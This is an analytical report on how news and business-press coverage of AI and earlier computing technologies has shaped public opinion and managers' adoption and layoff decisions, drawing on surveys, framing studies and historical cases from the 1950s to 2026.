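For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 possible developments, from better medical diagnosis to AI that regards humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of them. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

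| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts' average verdict was slightly negative. The experts and the public largely agreed about which developments were more likely (a correlation of 0.73), and disagreed most about a few striking ones. Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control. The experts thought it was more likely to improve health, but also to favour certain groups of people.

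Experts and the public also weighed risks and benefits differently. Perceived benefit predicted overall verdicts about three times as strongly as perceived risk among experts, but only twice as strongly among the public. The two groups might therefore reach different conclusions even if newspapers gave everybody the same facts.

Differences between the two samples, rather than expertise, may explain part of the gap. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51. Men and younger people tend to view AI more favourably. The researchers found many of the experts through their own academic contacts, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. People who have chosen a career in AI also have reasons to think well of it.

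German newspapers are an unlikely source of the public's lack of enthusiasm for AI. Biały and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,240 articles published in three German newspapers between 2016 and 2021, which classed 86% as positive. If readers simply absorbed the tone of the press, Germans should have been keen on AI. This does not rule out a media effect, because coverage may have become more negative after 2021 and the public's average depends on which 71 developments the researchers chose. But it does show that years of favourable coverage did not guarantee that the public would view AI favourably.

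The experts' view also doesn't prove that the public is wrong. Many AI researchers were badly mistaken about how soon AI would solve major mathematical problems, and knowing how a system works may not help them predict how employers or criminals will use it.

Experts rely on familiar stories about AI too. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and maps the themes of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million Twitter posts. The professionals used these stories, or frames, to keep up with new information, explain AI to colleagues and family, decide who was responsible for its effects and choose between competing goals. They disagreed about whether people design AI's abilities or they emerge from large amounts of computing, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow it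 down.

This suggests that people choose the frames that suit their needs instead of accepting whichever one a newspaper prints. But Anthis and colleagues interviewed only people who worked with AI, and did not test whether any article changed anyone's mind. Members of the public have less knowledge to check a story against, so they may depend more on the frames they are given.

### How large could the media effect be?

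Small changes in individual opinions can produce large changes in a poll. Suppose concern about AI follows a bell curve, and the 38% of people above a certain point tell Pew they are more concerned than excited. If everyone's concern rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the smallest gap in the robot experiment, the 38% becomes 42%. If it rises by 0.3, the largest gap, the 38% becomes 50%. The share actually rose from 38% to 52%, so an effect the size of the experiment's largest could account for most of the increase.

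This would, however, require everybody to switch from a positive story to a negative one, read it attentively and keep the resulting opinion for months. On the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues followed, the share of AI articles that mentioned danger rose by only about seven percentage points. If opinion depended only on that share, the effect would be 7% of 0.3 standard deviations, which would raise Pew's figure by less than one point.

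The second calculation leaves out the huge growth in the number of articles. Someone who had read nothing about AI in 2022 might have read a dozen articles by the following summer, and several would have mentioned danger. Researchers don't know whether the tenth such article adds as much worry as the first, or almost none.

A field experiment on other subjects gives some idea of what happens outside a survey. In a study published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on subjects such as immigration and climate in randomly chosen weeks. Twitter discussion of a subject rose by about a fifth on the first day, and the opinions people posted moved about two percentage points in the direction of the articles. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI.

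This evidence suggests that the tone of coverage had a lasting effect on opinion of a few percentage points. A much larger effect is possible but hard to reconcile with how little opinion has changed since 2023, despite three years of heavy coverage and the alarming news of 2026. Having any coverage at all probably had a larger effect than its tone. Most Americans had never used ChatGPT when they became more worried about AI, and many would hardly have known it existed without news reports.

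## What does the trade and business press tell managers, and do they act on it?

Trade journals and business magazines have mostly presented new machines as inevitable and profitable, and have warned that companies that wait to adopt them will lose to competitors. Managers have often bought computers and AI before anyone could show that the technology was worth the money. But salesmen, consultants and competitors gave managers the same advice, and researchers have not separated their influence from that of the articles.

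### The message in trade journals and business magazines

Duffy, Prahl and Ling (2022), in *The inexorable rise of the robots*, combined counts with close reading to study how trade journals write about workplace machinery. The journals treated the rise of machines as inevitable and gave the problems of human employees as the reason. They also promised that people and machines would work together and that this would save companies.

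This is close to a complete frame in Entman's sense, with staff as the problem and new equipment as the remedy. A manager who accepts it still has to decide when to automate and which machines to buy, but not whether to automate.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that such framing may influence management decisions, but they studied only the journals. Someone who subscribes to a journal about packaging equipment is probably already thinking of buying some, so the journals may repeat what their readers already believe. They also argue that scholars should judge trade journals by the needs of each industry instead of by standards meant for all journalism. That seems fair for an article comparing two robots, but less fair for the claim that robots are inevitable, because that forecast could be wrong in any industry.

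Business magazines were similarly favourable. Kubler (2017), in *New Economy, Who Dis?*, searched Forbes, Fortune and Harvard Business Review for articles containing both "economy" and "technology", and compared two periods of economic recovery. The search returned 139 articles, of which 72 made a claim about how technology affects the economy. An article could contain several of the four frames:

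| Frame | 1992–1998 (46 articles) | 2010–2016 (26 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth: technology raises profits or output | 89% | 85% |
| Market disruption: technology reorganises business | 80% | 69% |
| Social recomposition: technology changes life outside work | 54% | 50% |
| Employment: technology changes the number or kind of jobs | 30% | 42% |

Across both periods, Kubler recorded 181 uses of a frame, of which 102 were positive, 76 neutral and three negative. "Neutral" includes articles that described both good and bad effects, so the magazines did mention some drawbacks. But they almost never presented technology as mainly harmful, even when they wrote about jobs.

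The changes between the two periods are less certain. The employment frame appeared in 14 of the 46 earlier articles and 11 of the 26 later ones, a rise of 12 percentage points. The standard error of that rise, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is also about 12 points, so the rise could easily be due to which articles the magazines happened to print. Kubler was the only coder, and the articles concern technology in general rather than AI.

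The quoted articles suggest a change in what the magazines warned about. In 1994 Forbes expected an extraordinary boom that would benefit America and much of the rest of the world. By 2015 Harvard Business Review was telling companies that technology-driven competitors were squeezing their profits, and that they should disrupt themselves before others did. It now presented technology as a threat as well as an opportunity, but still advised companies to adopt it.

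In journalism's own trade press, the tone of automation coverage depended on whose work the machines would do. Editor & Publisher, a journal for the American newspaper industry, used the word "automation" 1,386 times between 1954 and 2015. Until the 1980s, the word usually meant printing plant equipment, such as typesetting machines, and articles and advertisements emphasised speed and savings. Software then reached the people who wrote and edited the news. A 1986 cartoon showed a robot cheerfully telling a startled journalist that it would replace him someday.

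Worry about jobs was more prominent in Quill, a magazine for working journalists, than in Editor & Publisher, which gave more weight to owners and managers. This pattern comes from close reading rather than counts of tone, but it is plausible because the people writing the articles had little to fear from a machine that replaced typesetters.

### How could an article lead to a purchase?

The most developed theory of how public talk about a technology reaches company decisions comes from Swanson and Ramiller (1997), in *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation*. An organizing vision is the shared public account of what a new technology is for and why firms should adopt it. Vendors, consultants, journalists, academics and early customers all contribute to it. The theory gives the vision three functions:

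1. It interprets the technology, so that a manager who has never seen an "AI agent" learns that it is something like a junior employee.
2. It makes adoption legitimate, so that the manager can propose it to the board without seeming eccentric.
3. It mobilises people and money, as consultants train staff, investors fund suppliers and universities start courses.

Swanson and Ramiller argued that the shared vision of a technology matters from the beginning. Earlier researchers had thought that the first companies to adopt a technology made their own rational calculations and that only later ones followed convention. Swanson and Ramiller expected a technology to spread slowly if its vision remained vague after the first companies had adopted it, because cautious companies would not know how to interpret it.

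Abrahamson (1996) gave a more sceptical account in *Management Fashion*. He defined a management fashion as a temporary shared belief that a technique is at the forefront of management progress. His "fashion setters" are consulting firms, management gurus, business schools and the business media. Thomas Davenport, one such guru, helped to launch business process reengineering, a 1990s fashion for redesigning a company's work around computers. He admitted that people like him "just kind of throw this stuff against the wall".

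Either account could be true even if no article changed a decision. Suppose a chief executive shows the board a Fortune article about AI and then buys an AI system. The article may have persuaded her, or a competitor's purchase may have persuaded her and she used the article to win over the board. In both cases, the article helped bring about the purchase. But if the competitor's purchase persuaded her and the board would have agreed anyway, the article made no difference.

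Researchers have good evidence that executives encounter these visions and form opinions of them. In *Organizing Visions for Information Technology and the Information Systems Executive Response*, Ramiller and Swanson (2003) interviewed and surveyed the executives who run companies' computer systems. These executives judged what they read rather than simply absorbing it. Their responses varied along four dimensions: whether they could make sense of a vision, whether they found it plausible, how important it seemed, and how sharply it would break with existing practice.

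Organisations differ in how freely they can respond to press coverage. *The multiplicity of organizing visions* (2017) used case studies to identify five groups: those that shape a vision for a technology, follow it, resist it, feel ambivalent about it, or adopt the technology under coercion. A small supplier whose largest customer insists on a particular system will buy it regardless of what the trade press prints.

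The theory has been popular with researchers. In *Organizing vision revisited and reimagined for a changing world*, Swanson, Ramiller and Wang (2025), two of whom created the theory, reviewed more than 150 publications that cite the original paper. They found applications to some 46 technologies, mostly in information systems research. This shows that the theory is useful for describing how technologies spread, but the number of applications is little evidence of how often a vision caused a purchase.

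Popular coverage might affect purchases just by getting a technology noticed. In *Popular Concepts beyond Organizations*, Wang (2009) repeats another researcher's example of a chief executive who reads about a wonderful new technology in an airline magazine and, after landing, demands that the head of computing act on it immediately. Wang argues that because managers have more information than they can attend to, they are more likely to adopt whatever the press mentions most.

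The study tested what makes a technology popular with the press. It counted the articles published each quarter about enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that joins a company's accounts, stock and staff records in one system. ERP received more coverage when the press was writing more about the business problems its promoters claimed it could solve, but coverage of the problem it was originally meant for did not have this effect. ERP received less coverage when closely related ideas were getting attention. These influences largely disappeared once ERP had passed its peak.

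The finding complicates the airline magazine story. If the same business problem leads journalists to write about a technology and managers to buy it, coverage and sales will rise together even if no manager reads the articles. In the late 1990s, for example, the fear that old software would fail in the year 2000 gave companies a reason to replace it and magazines a reason to write about replacements.

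### Does it pay to be fashionable?

Managers may follow technology fashions because doing so benefits them personally. In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, Wang (2010) studied 109 large American companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All had appeared in Fortune's ranking of the most admired companies and had reported their budgets for eight technologies or techniques. Each of the eight was fashionable at some time, and they included ERP, e-commerce and data warehouses but not AI.

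The researchers counted how often each company's name appeared in articles that also mentioned one of these technologies while it was gaining popularity. They then compared companies' mentions and investments with what happened afterwards:

| Outcome | More mentions beside a fashionable technology | More investment in one |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation score, next year | 0.52% higher for each 1% increase in mentions | 0.66 points higher per $1 million, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
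| Chief executive's pay, next year | About 0.27% higher for each 1% increase in mentions | About $45,000 higher per $1 million |
| Company performance | No difference | Worse the next year, better by the third |

The link between mentions and reputation held even for companies that had not invested in the technology. Chief executives' pay rose with investment regardless of how the company performed.

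The direction of these results is more believable than their size. If every $1 million added 0.66 points, less than $14 million would raise a company from the lowest possible reputation score to the highest, and companies this large could spend far more on computing. The figure can at best describe small differences between otherwise similar companies.

It is also uncertain what caused what, because an ambitious chief executive may attract reporters, buy new technology and negotiate high pay without any of these causing the others. Wang reduced this problem by measuring reputation and pay a year later. Wang also found that companies gained no reputation from technologies whose press coverage had already peaked, which supports the explanation based on fashion over the idea that any publicity was enough.

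The results show that managers had a reason to follow the press, since those who did had better reputations and higher pay before anyone knew whether the technology worked. The researchers did not ask what anyone read or why they invested, so the results do not show that managers knew about this reward or acted on it. The results also do not show that following fashion is foolish, since companies that invested did better by the third year and most of the eight innovations became an ordinary part of the companies' systems.

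### Were executives afraid of "giant brains"?

In the 1950s, popular newspapers and cartoonists portrayed the computer as an electronic brain that might replace managers, while business journals described it as a machine that companies needed to stay competitive.

Few people in business expected much from computers at first. History of Computer Communications cites a 1963 Business Week article that recalled the prevailing opinion of 1950, that eight or ten giant "electronic brains" would satisfy everyone's needs. Business journals became enthusiastic after 1953, when companies could buy or rent a computer. Harvard Business Review published General Electric's account of its new Univac in 1954, and its editors suggested that historians might one day trace a second industrial revolution to the purchase. A systems expert at Hughes Aircraft argued in 1953 that a company would need about five years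 to learn to use computers, so most had to start at once or let a competitor get ahead.

Managers bought computers on very little evidence. By February 1955 IBM had orders for 99 of its large business machines and had delivered few of them. The hardware for a typical large installation cost about $2 million. That year a Harvard researcher estimated that at most a dozen computers were doing administrative work for American businesses, and only two or three were in full operation. Yet annual shipments of computers rose from about $10 million to $250 million in the first four years of business computing.

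Managers had reasons to order computers early besides what they read in the business press. Salesmen bypassed office managers and went directly to the executives who controlled the money. Companies that had placed an order with IBM got priority for its programming courses and for practice time on its computers. Customers faced a wait of a year or two and could cancel in the meantime, so a sceptical manager could sensibly order a computer just to keep a place in the queue.

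The historian Charles Yood believes the popular image of the computer as a "giant brain" held business back. In Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, he calls this image perhaps the biggest reason that computers were slow to reach their potential. In IBM's archives he found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases that reflected a fear of computers. In one cartoon, a tearful executive explains that he is attached to a button on a computer because it does the job he did when he joined the company.

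The sales figures make it hard to believe that executives were too frightened to buy computers. Yood's argument better explains how companies used them. Most gave the machines simple tasks such as payroll, and senior executives were reluctant to hand over information to the young managers who ran them. But the Penn State article also gives two explanations unrelated to fear: early computers were too limited for more ambitious work, and even routine business decisions proved difficult to program. Cartoons are evidence of what editors thought readers would recognise, but they can't explain why a particular company used its computer only for payroll.

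Clerks had reason to be suspicious, though few lost their jobs. A 1961 government study of 20 companies found that nine of 2,800 employees affected by a new computer were laid off. Some employers instead moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

### Did IBM play down AI to calm its customers?

According to a popular story, IBM dropped AI research because it frightened customers. The story comes largely from Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, which NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI* quotes at length. IBM employees had written programs that played chess and draughts and proved theorems in geometry, and the New York Times and Scientific American had reported on this kind of work. According to McCorduck, IBM's sales executives worried that customers would find computers so "psychologically threatening" that they would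 refuse to buy them. The company therefore ran a sales campaign that portrayed the computer as a "quick moron" that could do only what people told it to do.

Other accounts support parts of the story. The Penn State article describes a public relations campaign by the whole business-machine industry to dispel the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs, which included testimony before Congress. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that IBM's interest in AI cooled and that an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for the field.

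IBM's motive is less certain. The National Research Council gives no reason for the company's change of mind, and McCorduck herself offers a second reason, that shareholders had complained to IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., about money wasted on playing games. IBM may also have seen little profit in AI. The company did not abandon the work completely. NCCU describes the projects as suspended, but the National Research Council reports that work on draughts and chess continued, and in 1967 IBM's research journal published new results from Arthur Samuel's draughts program.

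IBM therefore probably did play down the thinking machine in its advertising, and fear among customers was probably one reason. The evidence does not establish the claim that this fear ended IBM's AI research. If the story is right, press coverage influenced the company indirectly, through what its executives supposed customers believed. McCorduck's account does not show how many customers were frightened or whether the campaign reassured them.

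### The expert-systems boom and the warning of 1984

The business press took up AI again in the early 1980s, and in July 1984 Business Week told its readers that AI had arrived. Companies were building rule-based expert systems, and some worked well. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the parts for customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

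The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual convention the next month. *Machinery of the Mind*, a book about the researchers of the time, reports that the common refrain there was "Artificial intelligence has finally come of age". But one panel was titled "The Dark Ages of AI". Its chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, described deep unease among experienced researchers, who feared that expectations were too high. His worst case was that within five years the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles and Japan's Fifth Generation project would fail, start-ups would collapse and large companies would lose interest. The result would be what he called an "AI winter", in which nobody could get money for anything labelled AI.

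Histories of AI usually give a simpler version of the warning and attribute it to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, who was also on the panel. In that version, pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, and funders then cut their support, so gloomy coverage helps cause the cuts. In McDermott's scenario, the products fail first, and coverage could merely report the failure.

The order of events fits McDermott better:

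| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Researchers warn of a winter, and Fortune warns of "hoopla" |
| 1987 | The market for specialised AI computers collapses as cheaper general-purpose machines catch up |
| 1987–1989 | The Pentagon's research agency cuts its support for AI |
| 1988 | Complaints about AI's lack of progress peak in the New York Times |
| 1992 | The New York Times describes the Fifth Generation project as a failure |

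Researchers became uneasy first, as both versions predict. But customers had begun to abandon specialised AI computers before complaints in the New York Times peaked. This evidence comes from one general newspaper, and trade journals may have turned pessimistic sooner. Without a count of their coverage, managers may have read bad news in 1986 that the New York Times never printed.

A history column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a society for computing professionals, compares the bust to a change of fashion. It describes investors who no longer wanted to fund AI start-ups as the companies' sales slumped. But falling sales are a good reason to stop investing, regardless of fashion.

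The best evidence about companies' decisions comes from a telephone survey that Grandon Gill published in MIS Quarterly in 1995. He traced what happened to the first wave of commercial expert systems. Most fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Companies usually abandoned systems because users had not accepted them, their developers had left, nobody had arranged to maintain them, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure.

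Fashion could have influenced the last of these reasons, a change of priorities. Expert systems had passed their peak in the press by 1990, and Wang's later results suggest that companies gained no admiration for continuing to maintain them. But priorities can also change after a new chief executive arrives or a company has a bad year, and Gill's survey was not designed to measure the influence of the press. The departure of the builders is a simpler explanation, because an expert system needs somebody to update its rules.

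The label "artificial intelligence" went out of fashion even where the programs survived. In 1994 an Editor & Publisher columnist mocked the word "synergy" by likening it to artificial intelligence, as something people rarely heard about and almost never saw.

### Did 95% of AI pilots fail?

In August 2025 Fortune ran the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". The report was *The GenAI Divide*, from MIT's NANDA project, and the figure soon appeared throughout the business press. The business press rarely spreads negative messages about technology, so this case offers a chance to see whether managers reacted.

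The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. It distinguished general chatbots such as ChatGPT from tools designed for a specific task. The table shows the share of organisations that reached each stage.

| Stage | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
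| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Only 20% of organisations had piloted a task-specific tool, and 5% had successfully implemented one, so the success rate among those that tried was 5 ÷ 20 = 25%. The other 95% included the 80% that had never piloted one, so the figures do not mean that 95% of pilots failed. For chatbots, the success rate was 40 ÷ 50 = 80%.

The sample was also small and far from random. The report counted a tool as successfully implemented only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and some projects had been running for only months. NANDA's researchers had an interest in finding fault with existing tools, because NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents and the report recommended more adaptable systems of that general kind.

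Share prices of AI companies fell on 19 August. Reporters partly blamed the MIT figure and Sam Altman's remark a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI. Investors may have reacted to the headline, but the shares soon recovered.

Companies kept buying AI after the headline appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from less than $20 billion at the time to $100 billion by July 2026. Some of this revenue came from individual subscribers, and spending might have grown even faster without the headline. But if the message had strongly changed managers' decisions, it should have visibly affected these figures.

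Many managers had also abandoned projects before the best-known gloomy headline appeared. In a survey that S&P Global Market Intelligence published earlier in 2025, 42% of companies had given up most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year before. In 1987, too, companies' own disappointments came before the best-known gloomy headline.

### Why do executives invest before they see results?

Executives kept spending on AI although many reported little return. IBM's survey of 2,000 chief executives, published in May 2025, found that only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return. In PwC's survey of more than 4,400 chief executives, published in January 2026, 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, while 12% had seen both. IBM and PwC both sell AI services, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the poor results, though both can profit from offering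 to improve them.

In the IBM survey, 64% of chief executives agreed that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. The Hughes Aircraft expert made this argument for investing in 1953, and Harvard Business Review made it in 2015. The survey response is the most direct evidence that executives have accepted the argument and invested because of it.

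Executives' fear of their competitors isn't evidence that the press persuaded them. They can learn that fear by watching competitors or by hearing from salespeople what competitors have bought. The fear may also be rational. AI improved so quickly in 2026 that a company that waited for proof from the tools of 2024 would have been judging obsolete technology.

### Do companies dismiss people because of what they expect AI to do?

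In January 2026, Davenport, who had helped to launch reengineering, and Laks Srinivasan wrote in Harvard Business Review that companies were laying off workers because of AI's potential rather than its performance. In their December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives worldwide, 60% said that their organisations had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI, 39% by a small or moderate amount and 21% by a large one. Only 2% said that their organisations had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

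If these answers are accurate, people lost their jobs because executives expected AI to do work it could not yet do. The executives could not have learned this from their own results, so they must have formed their expectations from other sources, such as vendors, consultants, colleagues, personal experiments with chatbots and the press. The survey does not show how much each source contributed.

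The 60% figure is probably too high for companies in general. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that more than 80% of companies had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Its sample came from established panels of businesses, which should represent ordinary companies better. The questions also differed, so an executive who cancels two vacancies might report a reduction "in anticipation of AI" in one survey and no effect of AI on employment in the other.

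Layoff announcements are an even less reliable guide to what AI has done. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks the reasons American employers give for job cuts, counted 54,836 attributed to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of the 1.2 million cuts it recorded. American employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in an ordinary year, so the cuts they publicly attributed to AI equal less than 0.3% of that number.

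Employers can overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would shrink the company's office workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts that October, many reports linked them to his statement. Jassy then told investors that the cuts were not really about AI, "not right now at least", and attributed them to the company's culture. In March 2025 New York State began asking employers who report mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By early 2026 none of the companies that had filed reports, including Amazon, had ticked the box for automation.

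Investors can give executives a reason to mention AI. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, saying that AI allowed smaller teams to do more. The shares rose by more than a fifth in after-hours trading. Block had roughly tripled its staff between 2019 and 2023, so it might have needed to shrink anyway, and investors may have welcomed the lower wage bill more than the explanation. But a chief executive who blames AI looks more far-sighted than one who admits to having hired too many people. Wang found that companies associated with earlier fashions gained a similar reward.

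Bouquet, Sheffi and Kaboli (2026) propose that companies use news coverage to plan retraining and reorganise jobs. They trained software on two million news articles to score how exposed tasks, jobs and industries are to automation, based on the sentiment of the coverage. Their proposal is not evidence that any manager has used such scores. If companies did adopt them, reports of layoffs blamed on AI could raise the apparent risk to similar jobs elsewhere, even if AI had not caused those layoffs.
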